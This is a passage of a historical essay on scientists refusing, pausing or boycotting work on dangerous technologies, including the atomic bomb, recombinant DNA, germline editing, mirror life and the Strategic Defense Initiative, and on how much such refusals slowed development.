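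The Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that carbon itself was not the problem. Hanle told Army Ordnance much the same within months of Bothe's experiment, and Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist on the project, had predicted a low value in 1939. Publication might have led the Germans to look for purer graphite a little earlier, a much smaller effect than the traditional story implies. Secrecy may have hurt the Allies too, since British physicists, following French refugees who favored heavy water, also regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

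Stopping publication could also reveal secret work, because anyone who knew the field could notice that a whole subject was no longer being published. In 1940 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak had published a discovery about uranium in the *Physical Review*. According to JF Ptak Science Books, the paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists. In early 1942 Flerov looked through foreign journals for responses and found none. The leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they must be working on a bomb in secret, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet program. His letter was not Moscow's first warning, because Soviet intelligence had known about Western bomb research since September 1941. It also did not lead to an all-out effort, which began only after Hiroshima.

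### Refusing to build the bomb

In 1944 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat came to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. He wanted the Allies to have a weapon that would deter Hitler from using one. By the end of that year he had concluded that the war in Europe would end before the bomb was ready, and he asked to go home to Liverpool. According to a summary of an interview with Rotblat held by Digital Commonwealth, American authorities nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone. Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Security officers had compiled a thick dossier accusing him of spying, and his belongings disappeared on the train home.

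Los Alamos eventually employed about 3,000 technical staff. If Rotblat contributed as much as the average member, and nobody took over his work, his absence would have delayed the first test by less than two hours. The true effect could have been larger or smaller, but there is no sign that it mattered. According to Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash*, the pace of the project did not slacken even after Germany's defeat. Because Rotblat had to keep his reasons secret, he could not persuade colleagues to follow his example, and the public learned nothing. Attention came later, when he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995.

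Other scientists objected without leaving. In June 1945, a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the German refugee James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start a nuclear arms race. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb first in an uninhabited place. A panel of senior physicists, including Fermi and Lawrence, told the government they could devise no demonstration likely to end the war. In July, Szilard drafted a petition to President Truman, and 70 Chicago scientists signed it. It urged him not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms and refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibility. Officials did not pass it to Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

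Neither document threatened that scientists would stop working, and the threat would have been weak by then. The Chicago laboratory had largely finished its part of the work, and other people had the materials and the nearly complete weapon. Scientists would have had more power in 1942, when the project still depended on them to solve basic problems, but nearly all of them believed then that they were racing Hitler. Michael Aaron Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), notes that Germany was not actually racing them.

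### The dispute over the German physicists

Germany never started a nuclear weapons program on the American scale, and historians still disagree about whether its physicists held back on purpose. If they did, this would be the most consequential withdrawal of expert labor on record.

Heisenberg encouraged this view after the war. In a 1946 article, he wrote that the German physicists had tried from the beginning to keep control of the project and had used their influence to steer it away from weapons. He told a friend in 1948 that he would have considered it a crime to make atomic bombs for Hitler. The writer Robert Jungk spread the idea in a popular book, and the journalist Thomas Powers later developed it. According to HistoryNet's summary of Powers's account, Heisenberg's deliberate lack of zeal was "lethal, like a poison that leaves no trace," and a serious German effort from mid-1940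 might have produced a test in 1943.

A few facts fit this picture. Heisenberg never joined the Nazi party. In 1943, when the parents of Samuel Goudsmit, a Jewish physicist and former friend, were about to be sent to a concentration camp, Heisenberg took a considerable risk by writing to the authorities on their behalf. Another German physicist, Max von Laue, argued that anyone who openly refused would have faced catastrophe, whereas pretending to comply let physicists protect younger colleagues. People who fear punishment may well prefer to work slowly and say nothing, which would leave little evidence.

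Walker's case against the claim rests on wartime documents. Army Ordnance decided against expanding the research to an industrial scale because a bomb seemed too distant to affect the war. Heisenberg later attributed the decision to a June 1942 meeting in which he had played a large part, but the army had decided more than half a year earlier. A 150-page report to Army Ordnance, probably written by the physicist Kurt Diebner and younger scientists, had strongly recommended going ahead with the expansion. Walker accepts that some of the physicists, including Heisenberg, may not have wanted a German bomb, but he asks why they would have worked to prevent something they already knew could not happen before the war ended.

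The two sides also disagree about a set of secret recordings. In 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones, and recorded their reactions to the BBC's report on Hiroshima. TIME's review of Powers's book quotes Heisenberg as saying that the scientists had lacked the "moral courage" to ask for the thousands of workers a bomb would have needed. He may have meant that they had scruples, or only that they were afraid of promising too much. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's close colleague, suggested that the physicists had not really wanted to succeed, but Otto Hahn, a co-discoverer of fission, said he did not believe it. Physics Today's *Bomb Apologetics* describes the explanation the prisoners worked out after hearing the news as a "self-serving story."

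Goudsmit, who searched for German nuclear research as an American intelligence officer and whose parents died at Auschwitz, argued instead that Nazi rule had ruined German science and that Heisenberg's group had misunderstood how a bomb would work. Walker rejects this as well, since the documents show that the Germans understood the main principles. Reed (2025), reviewing Walker's most recent book in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes of the failure.

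Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* reports that historians generally took the transcripts as confirming Walker's analysis, though Walker himself once remarked that almost everyone finds support for their own side in them. The physicists' private reluctance is hard to disprove. But the army's reasons for the decision would have applied even if every physicist had been eager, so the German case is a poor example of a successful refusal.

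Even if Powers is wrong about Heisenberg, he is right that officials in 1941 relied on physicists to tell them whether a bomb was possible, because they could not judge this themselves. Dennis describes how Vannevar Bush, who organized American military research, set up three scientific committees in turn and asked President Roosevelt for a full-scale research effort only after the last one reported that a bomb was feasible within a reasonable time. Experts in a very young field can influence a technology through their forecasts as well as their labor. Their forecasts lose this influence once somebody shows that the technology works; after Hiroshima, no physicist could plausibly tell a government that a bomb was impossible.

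Open refusal did not stop military research in Germany. In 1939 the authorities told Peter Debye, the Dutch director of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics, that he would have to become a German citizen to manage military research there. He refused and left for Cornell, and Diebner took over.

### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s, four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts wondered how many more would follow, a question they called the "Nth country problem." In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, decided to find out how far a small group could get without secret information.

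Livermore chose two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon that would give a small country real influence in its foreign relations. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left for a regular job at the laboratory the next year. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the physicists had little or no experience with nuclear physics. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the experiment's declassified records, but officials removed nearly all the technical content.

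The physicists could read anything unclassified but had to avoid all classified information. The laboratory gave them unclassified computing and technical help. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that no expert's reaction could give away an answer.

Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took about three years of part-time effort, which the laboratory counted as three person-years. Dobson and Selden finished their report in December 1966 and submitted the design to a hypothetical test in April 1967. They then spent months briefing government agencies before learning the result. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of about the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. A State Department announcement called the design workable.

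Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden knew that such a weapon was possible, which some of the world's best physicists had not known twenty-five years earlier. They could also draw on two decades of published work on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. But Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have succeeded, and said that these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also never built their device. Experts approved the design, relying on experience that the three young physicists did not have.

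### Could the skill be lost?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi seem to reach the opposite conclusion in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They argue that nuclear weapons depend heavily on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice rather than from documents. If everyone stopped designing and building the weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the skill would die with the people who had it. A later government would have to reinvent the bomb, even if it had the old drawings.

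The founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated the practical work of building a bomb. In 1942 the physicist John Manley planned a laboratory for 43 people, including five secretaries. Eugene Wigner warned Edward Teller not to join because he thought the job would be too easy. The technical staff grew to 3,000 because many engineering tasks that had seemed simple turned out to be hard.

Later programs began with more information but were no faster:

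| Country | Program began | First test | Years | Worked with people from an earlier program? | Tried to copy an earlier design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

Soviet designers had a detailed description of an American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still had to repeat most of the experiments and calculations. The British had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos. In 1944 they planned a postwar atomic research center with fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the program employed over 5,000, more than 1,000 of them on weapons. Even in the United States, the first two devices tested by the new Livermore laboratory failed in 1953. Its designers had full access to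 Los Alamos's written records, though they had deliberately tried something different from the Los Alamos designs.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said that even the best computer programs left out important physics and that designing weapons required judgment, which they had developed by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing designs tested. Dennis reports that an excellent astrophysicist needed about ten years to become a creative weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 people at that level even at the height of the Cold War. During a voluntary halt to testing that began in 1958, some senior staff left and the remaining designers came to trust their calculations more, but testing exposed a serious error when it resumed.

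MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. The designers may have stressed judgment because they opposed a test ban, and most of them worked on sophisticated weapons rather than crude ones. The first test in each later country seems to have succeeded, which is surprising if the skill is hard to transfer. The times in the table include producing the nuclear material, often with much less money than the Americans had, so they don't show how long the design work alone would have taken. A future program would also know that a bomb can be built, and could recruit engineers from civilian nuclear power.

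The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. The Livermore trial concerned a design on paper, while MacKenzie and Spinardi mainly study what it takes to produce and maintain working weapons. Frank himself thought understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints. Both bodies of evidence fit Dennis's conclusion that a program without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop.

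This gives experts who want to prevent a technology only modest power. Lack of experience may account for part of the four or five years that the Soviet and British programs took. For the skill to disappear, nearly every practitioner in every country would have to give up the work until the last of them had died or forgotten how to do it. Scientists could not arrange that without their governments. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of disarmament, alongside dismantling the materials and institutions that sustain the weapons.

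### From controlling people to controlling material

During the war, officials protected the bomb by controlling documents, restricting what scientists could tell one another, following their movements and silencing Rotblat when he left the project. In 1946 Congress barred sharing nuclear information even with the British. These controls lost much of their value as knowledge spread through spying, official publications and ordinary research. By the late 1980s, MacKenzie and Spinardi note, an illustrated coffee-table book discussed bomb design.

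Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, has remained much harder to obtain. The Livermore team's supporting study estimated that plutonium production would be a small country's main expense, at about $60 million for the plant and $10 million a year to run it, in 1960s money. During the war, as many as 45,000 people at one time worked on building the American plutonium reactors, 15 times the final technical staff of Los Alamos. Plants of this kind are large and hard to hide, and inspectors can measure what goes in and out of them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies on this. International inspectors check the nuclear material of countries that have promised not to build weapons. The National Security Archive still describes access to such material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

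Iraq's program shows that bomb material is scarce partly because few people know how to run the plants that make it. From the mid-1970s, Iraq spent heavily, gathered the published literature and bought advanced equipment from Western companies. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which probably removed its intended source of plutonium and left it with the harder task of enriching uranium. Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote in a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that Iraq had not made enough material for one bomb by its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. A shortage of skilled people had held back both the enrichment and the weapon design.

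Weapon designers and fissile material are complements, so a refusal to work slows production only if it reduces the supply of whichever is scarcer. Suppose a country can produce enough material for two weapons a year and has enough designers for 20. Half the designers could quit in protest and it would still make two weapons a year. If the specialists who run the enrichment plant quit, however, every week of lost production would mean fewer weapons. Once expertise is common and another input is scarce, as computing power may be in AI, the experts who supply the scarce input have the most power over the pace of development.

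They will usually have less power than whoever owns or regulates it. A government can close a plant or stop a shipment without persuading thousands of individuals, and can keep doing so after public concern has faded. But its reasons may have little to do with those of worried scientists. The American and Soviet governments tried to keep fissile material away from other countries while building tens of thousands of weapons themselves.

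Control over material can also fail, and MacKenzie and Spinardi saw alarming signs of this in the former Soviet Union. A government or terrorist group that could buy the material would then need only the skill to turn it into a weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that people willing to take shortcuts would manage this fairly quickly.

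## Gene splicing and mirror life: pauses agreed by the researchers themselves

Leo Szilard's pact of 1939 failed because one laboratory would not join. In 1974, a group of American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with DNA, and they complied. According to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists had not tried to police themselves this way since Szilard's attempt. Biologists later agreed not to make gene-edited babies, but a Chinese team did so in 2018. Since 2024, many biologists have also pledged not to create mirror life, a kind of organism that does not yet exist.

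### The experiments that stopped

Recombinant DNA technology, or gene splicing, joins pieces of DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was one of its pioneers. He was working with DNA from a tumor virus when Robert Pollack, a colleague at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, warned that the spliced DNA might endanger laboratory workers if it got into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put it into bacteria, but he could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the work.

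By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it copied itself and worked. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy asked Berg for help, and he gathered a small committee in April 1974. The committee's letter appeared in *Science* on July 26.

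In that letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- Making new plasmids (small pieces of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass on) that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. This included new combinations of resistance to antibiotics that doctors use.
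- Joining DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The letter asked researchers to weigh carefully any plans to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but not to stop such work. The rest of molecular biology continued as before.

Few laboratories could do this work in 1974. The letter mentions "several groups" planning it, and every gene-splicing experiment it cites involved at least one of its 11 signers. So the people asking for the pause were largely the people who had to keep it. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". It lasted seven months, until a conference in February 1975. For the committee members, it lasted about ten months if they stopped when they met in April 1974.

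Berg had several advantages over Szilard. The French physicists had seen Szilard as an outsider, whereas Berg's committee included the field's leaders and wrote on behalf of the National Academy. The committee also asked for much less. Biologists who kept the pause could go on publishing and had plenty of other experiments to do, and the committee promised an international meeting early the next year. They also didn't need to worry that a wartime enemy would use those months to get ahead.

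### From goodwill to grant conditions

About 150 scientists attended the meeting at the Asilomar conference center in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict safety rules. They kept a few experiments off limits, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) received official approval that May, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in the summer of 1976.

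The guidelines set levels of physical and biological containment for each type of experiment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria. At the middle level, researchers had to use a strain with only about a one in 100 million chance of each bacterium surviving outside the laboratory.

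The NIH funded the vast majority of gene-splicing research in the United States, so it could enforce these rules by withholding grants. During the pause, a biologist who went ahead with a deferred experiment risked the anger of colleagues, but after 1976 that biologist could lose the laboratory's funding. The rules could therefore work even after the field had grown far beyond the few groups that knew one another in 1974. They did not bind companies that paid for their own research, which soon began to matter because Boyer had co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech a few months before the guidelines came out.

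The pause itself had little effect on pace. It set the two types of experiment back seven months if work on them stopped completely and then resumed at the old speed. The containment rules somewhat further delayed laboratories that had to build new facilities. The National Library of Medicine's history says the pause slowed progress only briefly, and that the rules then helped the research move forward. The guidelines allowed for changes as researchers learned more, and within a few years experience had convinced most biologists that the dangers were minimal.

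Its effect on policy lasted much longer. An 11-member committee had asked the NIH for an advisory body and safety guidelines, and the committee got both within two years. Members of Congress proposed laws to control the research, but none passed.

### Was the pause too short and too narrow?

Interviewed for the *MIT Technology Review* article *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian of science Luis Campos disputes Asilomar's reputation as a model of how scientists should govern themselves. He calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides, technical questions dominated, and nobody spoke about the people the technology would affect. By his account, the participants started drawing up guidelines only after the lawyers raised liability and laboratory leaks.

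The letter asked for a delay only until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Some critics wanted a longer pause, or one that lasted until society had debated genetic engineering as a whole, but the organizers never proposed either. People probably complied partly because the pause had an end in sight. An open-ended ban would have required young biologists to give up a promising line of work because of a danger that, as the letter admitted, nobody had demonstrated.

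That answers the complaint about length better than the complaint about who took part. The biologists defined the problem as laboratory safety, which they were well placed to solve, and left out questions about who should own or profit from altered organisms. People outside the field had not agreed to this division of labor, and in July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, voted for its own moratorium.

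### He Jiankui and the limits of a norm

Four decades later, biologists faced a similar question about human embryos. CRISPR, a gene-editing method that came into wide use after 2012, made it far easier to change a chosen gene. Changes to an embryo can pass to all descendants of the person it becomes. In 2015, a UNESCO bioethics committee said that doctors should intervene in the human genome only "without enacting modifications for descendants" and called for a moratorium (UN News, 2015). An international summit of scientists that December said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

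In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos his team had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, so that the girls would resist infection. Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment almost at once. A few American researchers had known about the plan but had not made it public. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and chaired the summit where He presented the work, called the episode a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community.

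Most of the field had kept to the norm, and it may well have discouraged others. But by 2018, laboratories all over the world used CRISPR, and fertility clinics already had the skills to handle embryos, so He Jiankui did not need any of the leading gene-editing researchers to join in.

Suppose a single breach is enough to cause the harm, and each capable team has a 1% chance of breaking the norm, whatever the others do. With ten teams, the chance of at least one breach is about 10%. With 100 it is 63%, and with 1,000 a breach is almost certain. Real teams influence one another, and open condemnation lowers each team's chance of a breach, but a norm that works well among ten laboratories can fail among a thousand, even if their members are just as conscientious.

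Here, too, authorities added rules to the researchers' voluntary restraint, this time after the fact. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. A committee advising the World Health Organization (WHO) said it would be "irresponsible at this time" to proceed with clinical uses of heritable editing. In *WHO Asserts Leadership on Human Genome Editing*, the Center for Genetics and Society asks why, in that case, the committee did not endorse a moratorium.

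### The mirror life warning

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses only one form of most of them. Its proteins are made from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some of the opposite versions, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror organism would consist entirely of reversed molecules. It could not evolve from existing life, so somebody would have to build it.

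Immune systems detect and attack bacteria largely through molecules that fit together by shape, and a mirror bacterium's molecules might not fit. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and most antibiotics would probably fail. It could still grow on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol. In the worst case, it would spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

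Chemists at Purdue University had briefly noted some of this in 1992, but few people pursued it. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favorite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes. Glass recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. Later that year the foundation gave $4 million to a group that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota. Chinese and European funders also backed work toward mirror biological systems.

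Around the same time, the biologist Kevin Esvelt began studying the risks with funding from Open Philanthropy. In 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman hoped so too and consulted immunologists and ecologists, but none of them could find a flaw in Esvelt's reasoning. By late 2023 the effort had become an organized attempt to disprove the claim that mirror cells would be catastrophic. Adamala took part and changed her mind. Glass followed in early 2024, after realizing that his two decades of work on synthetic cells might help someone build a mirror cell.

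*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Science* that December, with a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors worked in nine countries, including China, India and Brazil. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. The group concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

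Some signers were giving up their own research. Adamala and Glass write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they had started developing a mirror cell in about 2018 and had looked forward to seeing the field succeed. Adamala stopped that research. Many of the other signers were immunologists, ecologists or biosecurity experts, who had no such project to abandon but could judge the danger better than the researchers trying to build mirror cells.

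Berg's committee had asked scientists to stop first and let rules follow, but Adamala and colleagues immediately asked funders not to pay for work aimed at creating mirror life and authorities not to permit it. They also suggested considering whether to monitor purchases of the mirror-image building blocks of DNA and RNA. They wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but proposed no new restrictions on most research with mirror molecules.

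### What funders and governments have done

Funders have acted most clearly. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism, and Renaissance Philanthropy announced a similar refusal in November 2025. Britain's public research funder went less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that earlier projects to build mirror systems have shrunk or ended.

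International bodies have mostly issued advice. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) repeated the case against building them and found few benefits beyond scientific curiosity. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that progress on mirror molecules could lower the cost of making a mirror organism and so allow more people to try. The US National Academies held a workshop on the subject, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which has several members from China, is preparing recommendations for governments.

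Governments have done less. The scientists briefed officials in Washington, London and Singapore before publishing. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland in early 2026 that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not put a moratorium in place. He thought a ban on research aimed directly at mirror life should be uncontroversial. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) urged the United States to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are, and to work with China on shared restraint.

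*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism. Kalra and colleagues, however, note that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, and they expect that some scientists may pursue one despite the warnings.

The main disagreement is about research that could lead to mirror organisms. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins, and a mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for drugs more efficiently than chemists can. Adamala and some others would stop short of building one, because they think a working mirror ribosome would make the remaining steps to a mirror organism fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who runs a leading mirror-molecule laboratory and did not sign the warning, disagrees. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*,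 Zhu (2025) calls for bridging the divide over the field's benefits and risks, and Zhu told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Other skeptics point out that immune systems already recognize some sugars in both left- and right-handed forms. Fady wants laboratories to use mirror molecules to test the claims about immunity, which would not require building an organism.

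### Why this pause is easier to keep

The mirror life pause, which some people in AI safety want AI researchers to copy, has required its participants to give up relatively little so far. In November 2026, RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* still estimated that the technology was 10 to 30 years away. A scientist who abandons a project that distant loses the chance to complete it and perhaps a grant, but has no finished result that a rival could soon publish. In 1939, by contrast, Joliot's group had already finished its measurements and had competitors close behind.

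Few people have the necessary skills, either. The Sloan Foundation (2025) describes Build-A-Cell, an international network for research on synthetic cells, as having more than 100 scientists from about 100 laboratories. Most of them work on non-mirror cells, so probably far fewer could lead a mirror project. Organizers can talk to nearly everyone in a group of that size, and anyone who started a mirror project would have trouble hiding it from colleagues.

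Weak demand may help even more. In the earlier table, employers who badly needed the work replaced 83% of the lost labor. With the same supply elasticity, employers who could easily do without it (a demand elasticity of 2) would replace only 20%. Funders can do without mirror bacteria. The bacteria's most plausible use is making mirror molecules, which chemists can produce in other ways. No company has built a business on the bacteria either, so when Adamala stopped, nobody had much reason to pay someone else to take over.

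These advantages could fade well before the technology arrives. Thirty years is long enough to train several generations of biologists, and progress on ordinary synthetic cells and mirror molecules will make the remaining steps easier. A pause among today's specialists also gives almost no evidence of whether it is working, because a field at least a decade from success looks much the same whether people are holding back or stuck. Kalra and colleagues warn that there may be few reliable signs that someone is getting close to creating mirror life. Scientists who want a mirror ribosome for making drugs can still try to build one without aiming to make a living cell.

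## The physicists' boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative

On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), looked for ways to destroy Soviet missiles in flight using lasers, particle beams and interceptor rockets, some of them based in space. Critics called it Star Wars. By 1985 the government was proposing to spend $26 billion on it over five years.

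In 1985, many university physicists began pledging to refuse research money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) because they thought the defense would not work and would speed up the arms race. SDI's managers wanted a great deal of research and had the money to pay for it, whereas few funders badly wanted the mirror-life work that biologists gave up.

### The pledge

That spring, SDI's Office of Innovative Science and Technology, which funded exploratory research, set out to recruit university scientists. The campaign quickly drew about 3,000 inquiries, and the office described the academic response as "immediate and overwhelming". In mid-June, postdoctoral researcher David Wright and graduate student Lisbeth Gronlund began circulating a petition against SDI at Cornell University. Physicists John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois, and the organizers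 later combined the two.

Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". In the early Cornell version, which Physics Today printed, they argued that both the program and its political acceptance depended on individual scientists and engineers taking part. In the version quoted by the American Physical Society (APS), the main association of American physicists, they focused on legitimacy, arguing that researchers who took part would lend their institution's name to "a program of dubious scientific validity" while it was seeking more support in Congress. The signers hoped to persuade Congress and the public to stop backing the program.

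By May 13, 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the boycott pledge, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The signers included majorities in 59 physics departments. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by September 1985, and NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* reported shares of 75% in physics and 60% in mathematics at Princeton. At the country's top 20 physics departments, 57% of professors signed, according to a 1986 report reprinted in Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN*.

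Scientists at government and industrial laboratories wrote to Congress instead. *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986) disputed the administration's suggestion that almost all scientists supported SDI, but its signers did not promise to refuse the work. Laboratory staff rarely chose who paid for their research, so for some a pledge would have meant promising to resign.

### Who was left to do the work

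The laboratories and companies that the pledge did not reach were doing nearly all of the research. The General Accounting Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress, and GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986) gives this breakdown of $959 million in contracts from the 1985 budget:

| Type of contractor | Amount (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | $799.7 | 83.4% |
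| Other nonprofit organizations | $78.0 | 8.1% |
| Energy Department national laboratories | $62.9 | 6.6% |
| Universities and other educational institutions | $18.6 | 1.9% |

These figures probably understate the role of the weapons laboratories, because the Energy Department also paid directly for research on nuclear-powered weapons. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) reports that the department received about $751 million for SDI research in 1987. Some universities also ran large separate laboratories, which the table may not count as universities. A letter in MIT's student newspaper said SDI supported about a quarter of the research at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

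If 57% of the academics who would have done SDI research had refused and nobody had replaced them, the program would have lost 57% of academics' 1.9% share of its contract work, or about 1.1% of the total. The Innovative Science office was growing quickly, and its 1986 budget of $111 million was 4% of SDI's total. Even if all of that money had been meant for universities, which it was not, the same refusal would have removed only 2.3% of the program.

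The office also had plenty of other people to choose from. It had awarded 94 research contracts from its 1985 funds, so the 3,000 inquiries came to about 32 per contract. Its budget then roughly quadrupled, but even if the number of contracts had quadrupled too, there would have been about eight inquiries for each. Many inquiries were presumably idle or unpromising, and some of the people who made them may later have signed the pledge. Still, the office could have lost most of them and awarded every contract, much as a British medical school fills its places when an applicant drops out.

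Many signers also worked in fields that SDI had little reason to fund, and their refusal took no researchers away from the program if they would never have applied for its money. The pledge's best-known signers included the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar and the particle theorist Steven Weinberg. The director of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of faculty members had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Physics Today reported that those most likely to take part worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams.

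Charles reported in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* (1988) that even at Cornell, where the pledge began, the electrical engineer J.R. Shealy used SDI money for research on growing semiconductor crystals. For Shealy, the program was a way to fund that research and had little to do with shooting down missiles.

### Did the boycott slow any research?

There is no good evidence that the boycott hindered the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The budget of SDI's Innovative Science office rose from $28 million to $111 million in the year when most of the boycotters signed. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to SDI's director, acknowledged the signers' "strong feelings" but said that they were a small percentage of the technical community and that very little SDI work was basic research. Worden had good reason to play the boycott down, but the contract figures support him.

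A few university projects may have started late or gone to weaker teams, and officials may have been somewhat short of talent. In 1986 the Pentagon announced a new institute to give SDI technical support, partly to attract top scientists and engineers. But it also wanted quick advice from people with no conflict of interest, so the plan is weak evidence of the boycott's effect.

The boycott may have hurt SDI far more than a 1.9% share of spending implies if one of the refusers would have found an idea the program lacked. Evidence from the deaths of star scientists suggests that some researchers supply ideas their collaborators cannot replace, and several SDI weapons depended on physics that nobody had yet demonstrated. Nobody can rule out such a loss, but the laboratories and contractors also employed capable physicists working on the same problems.

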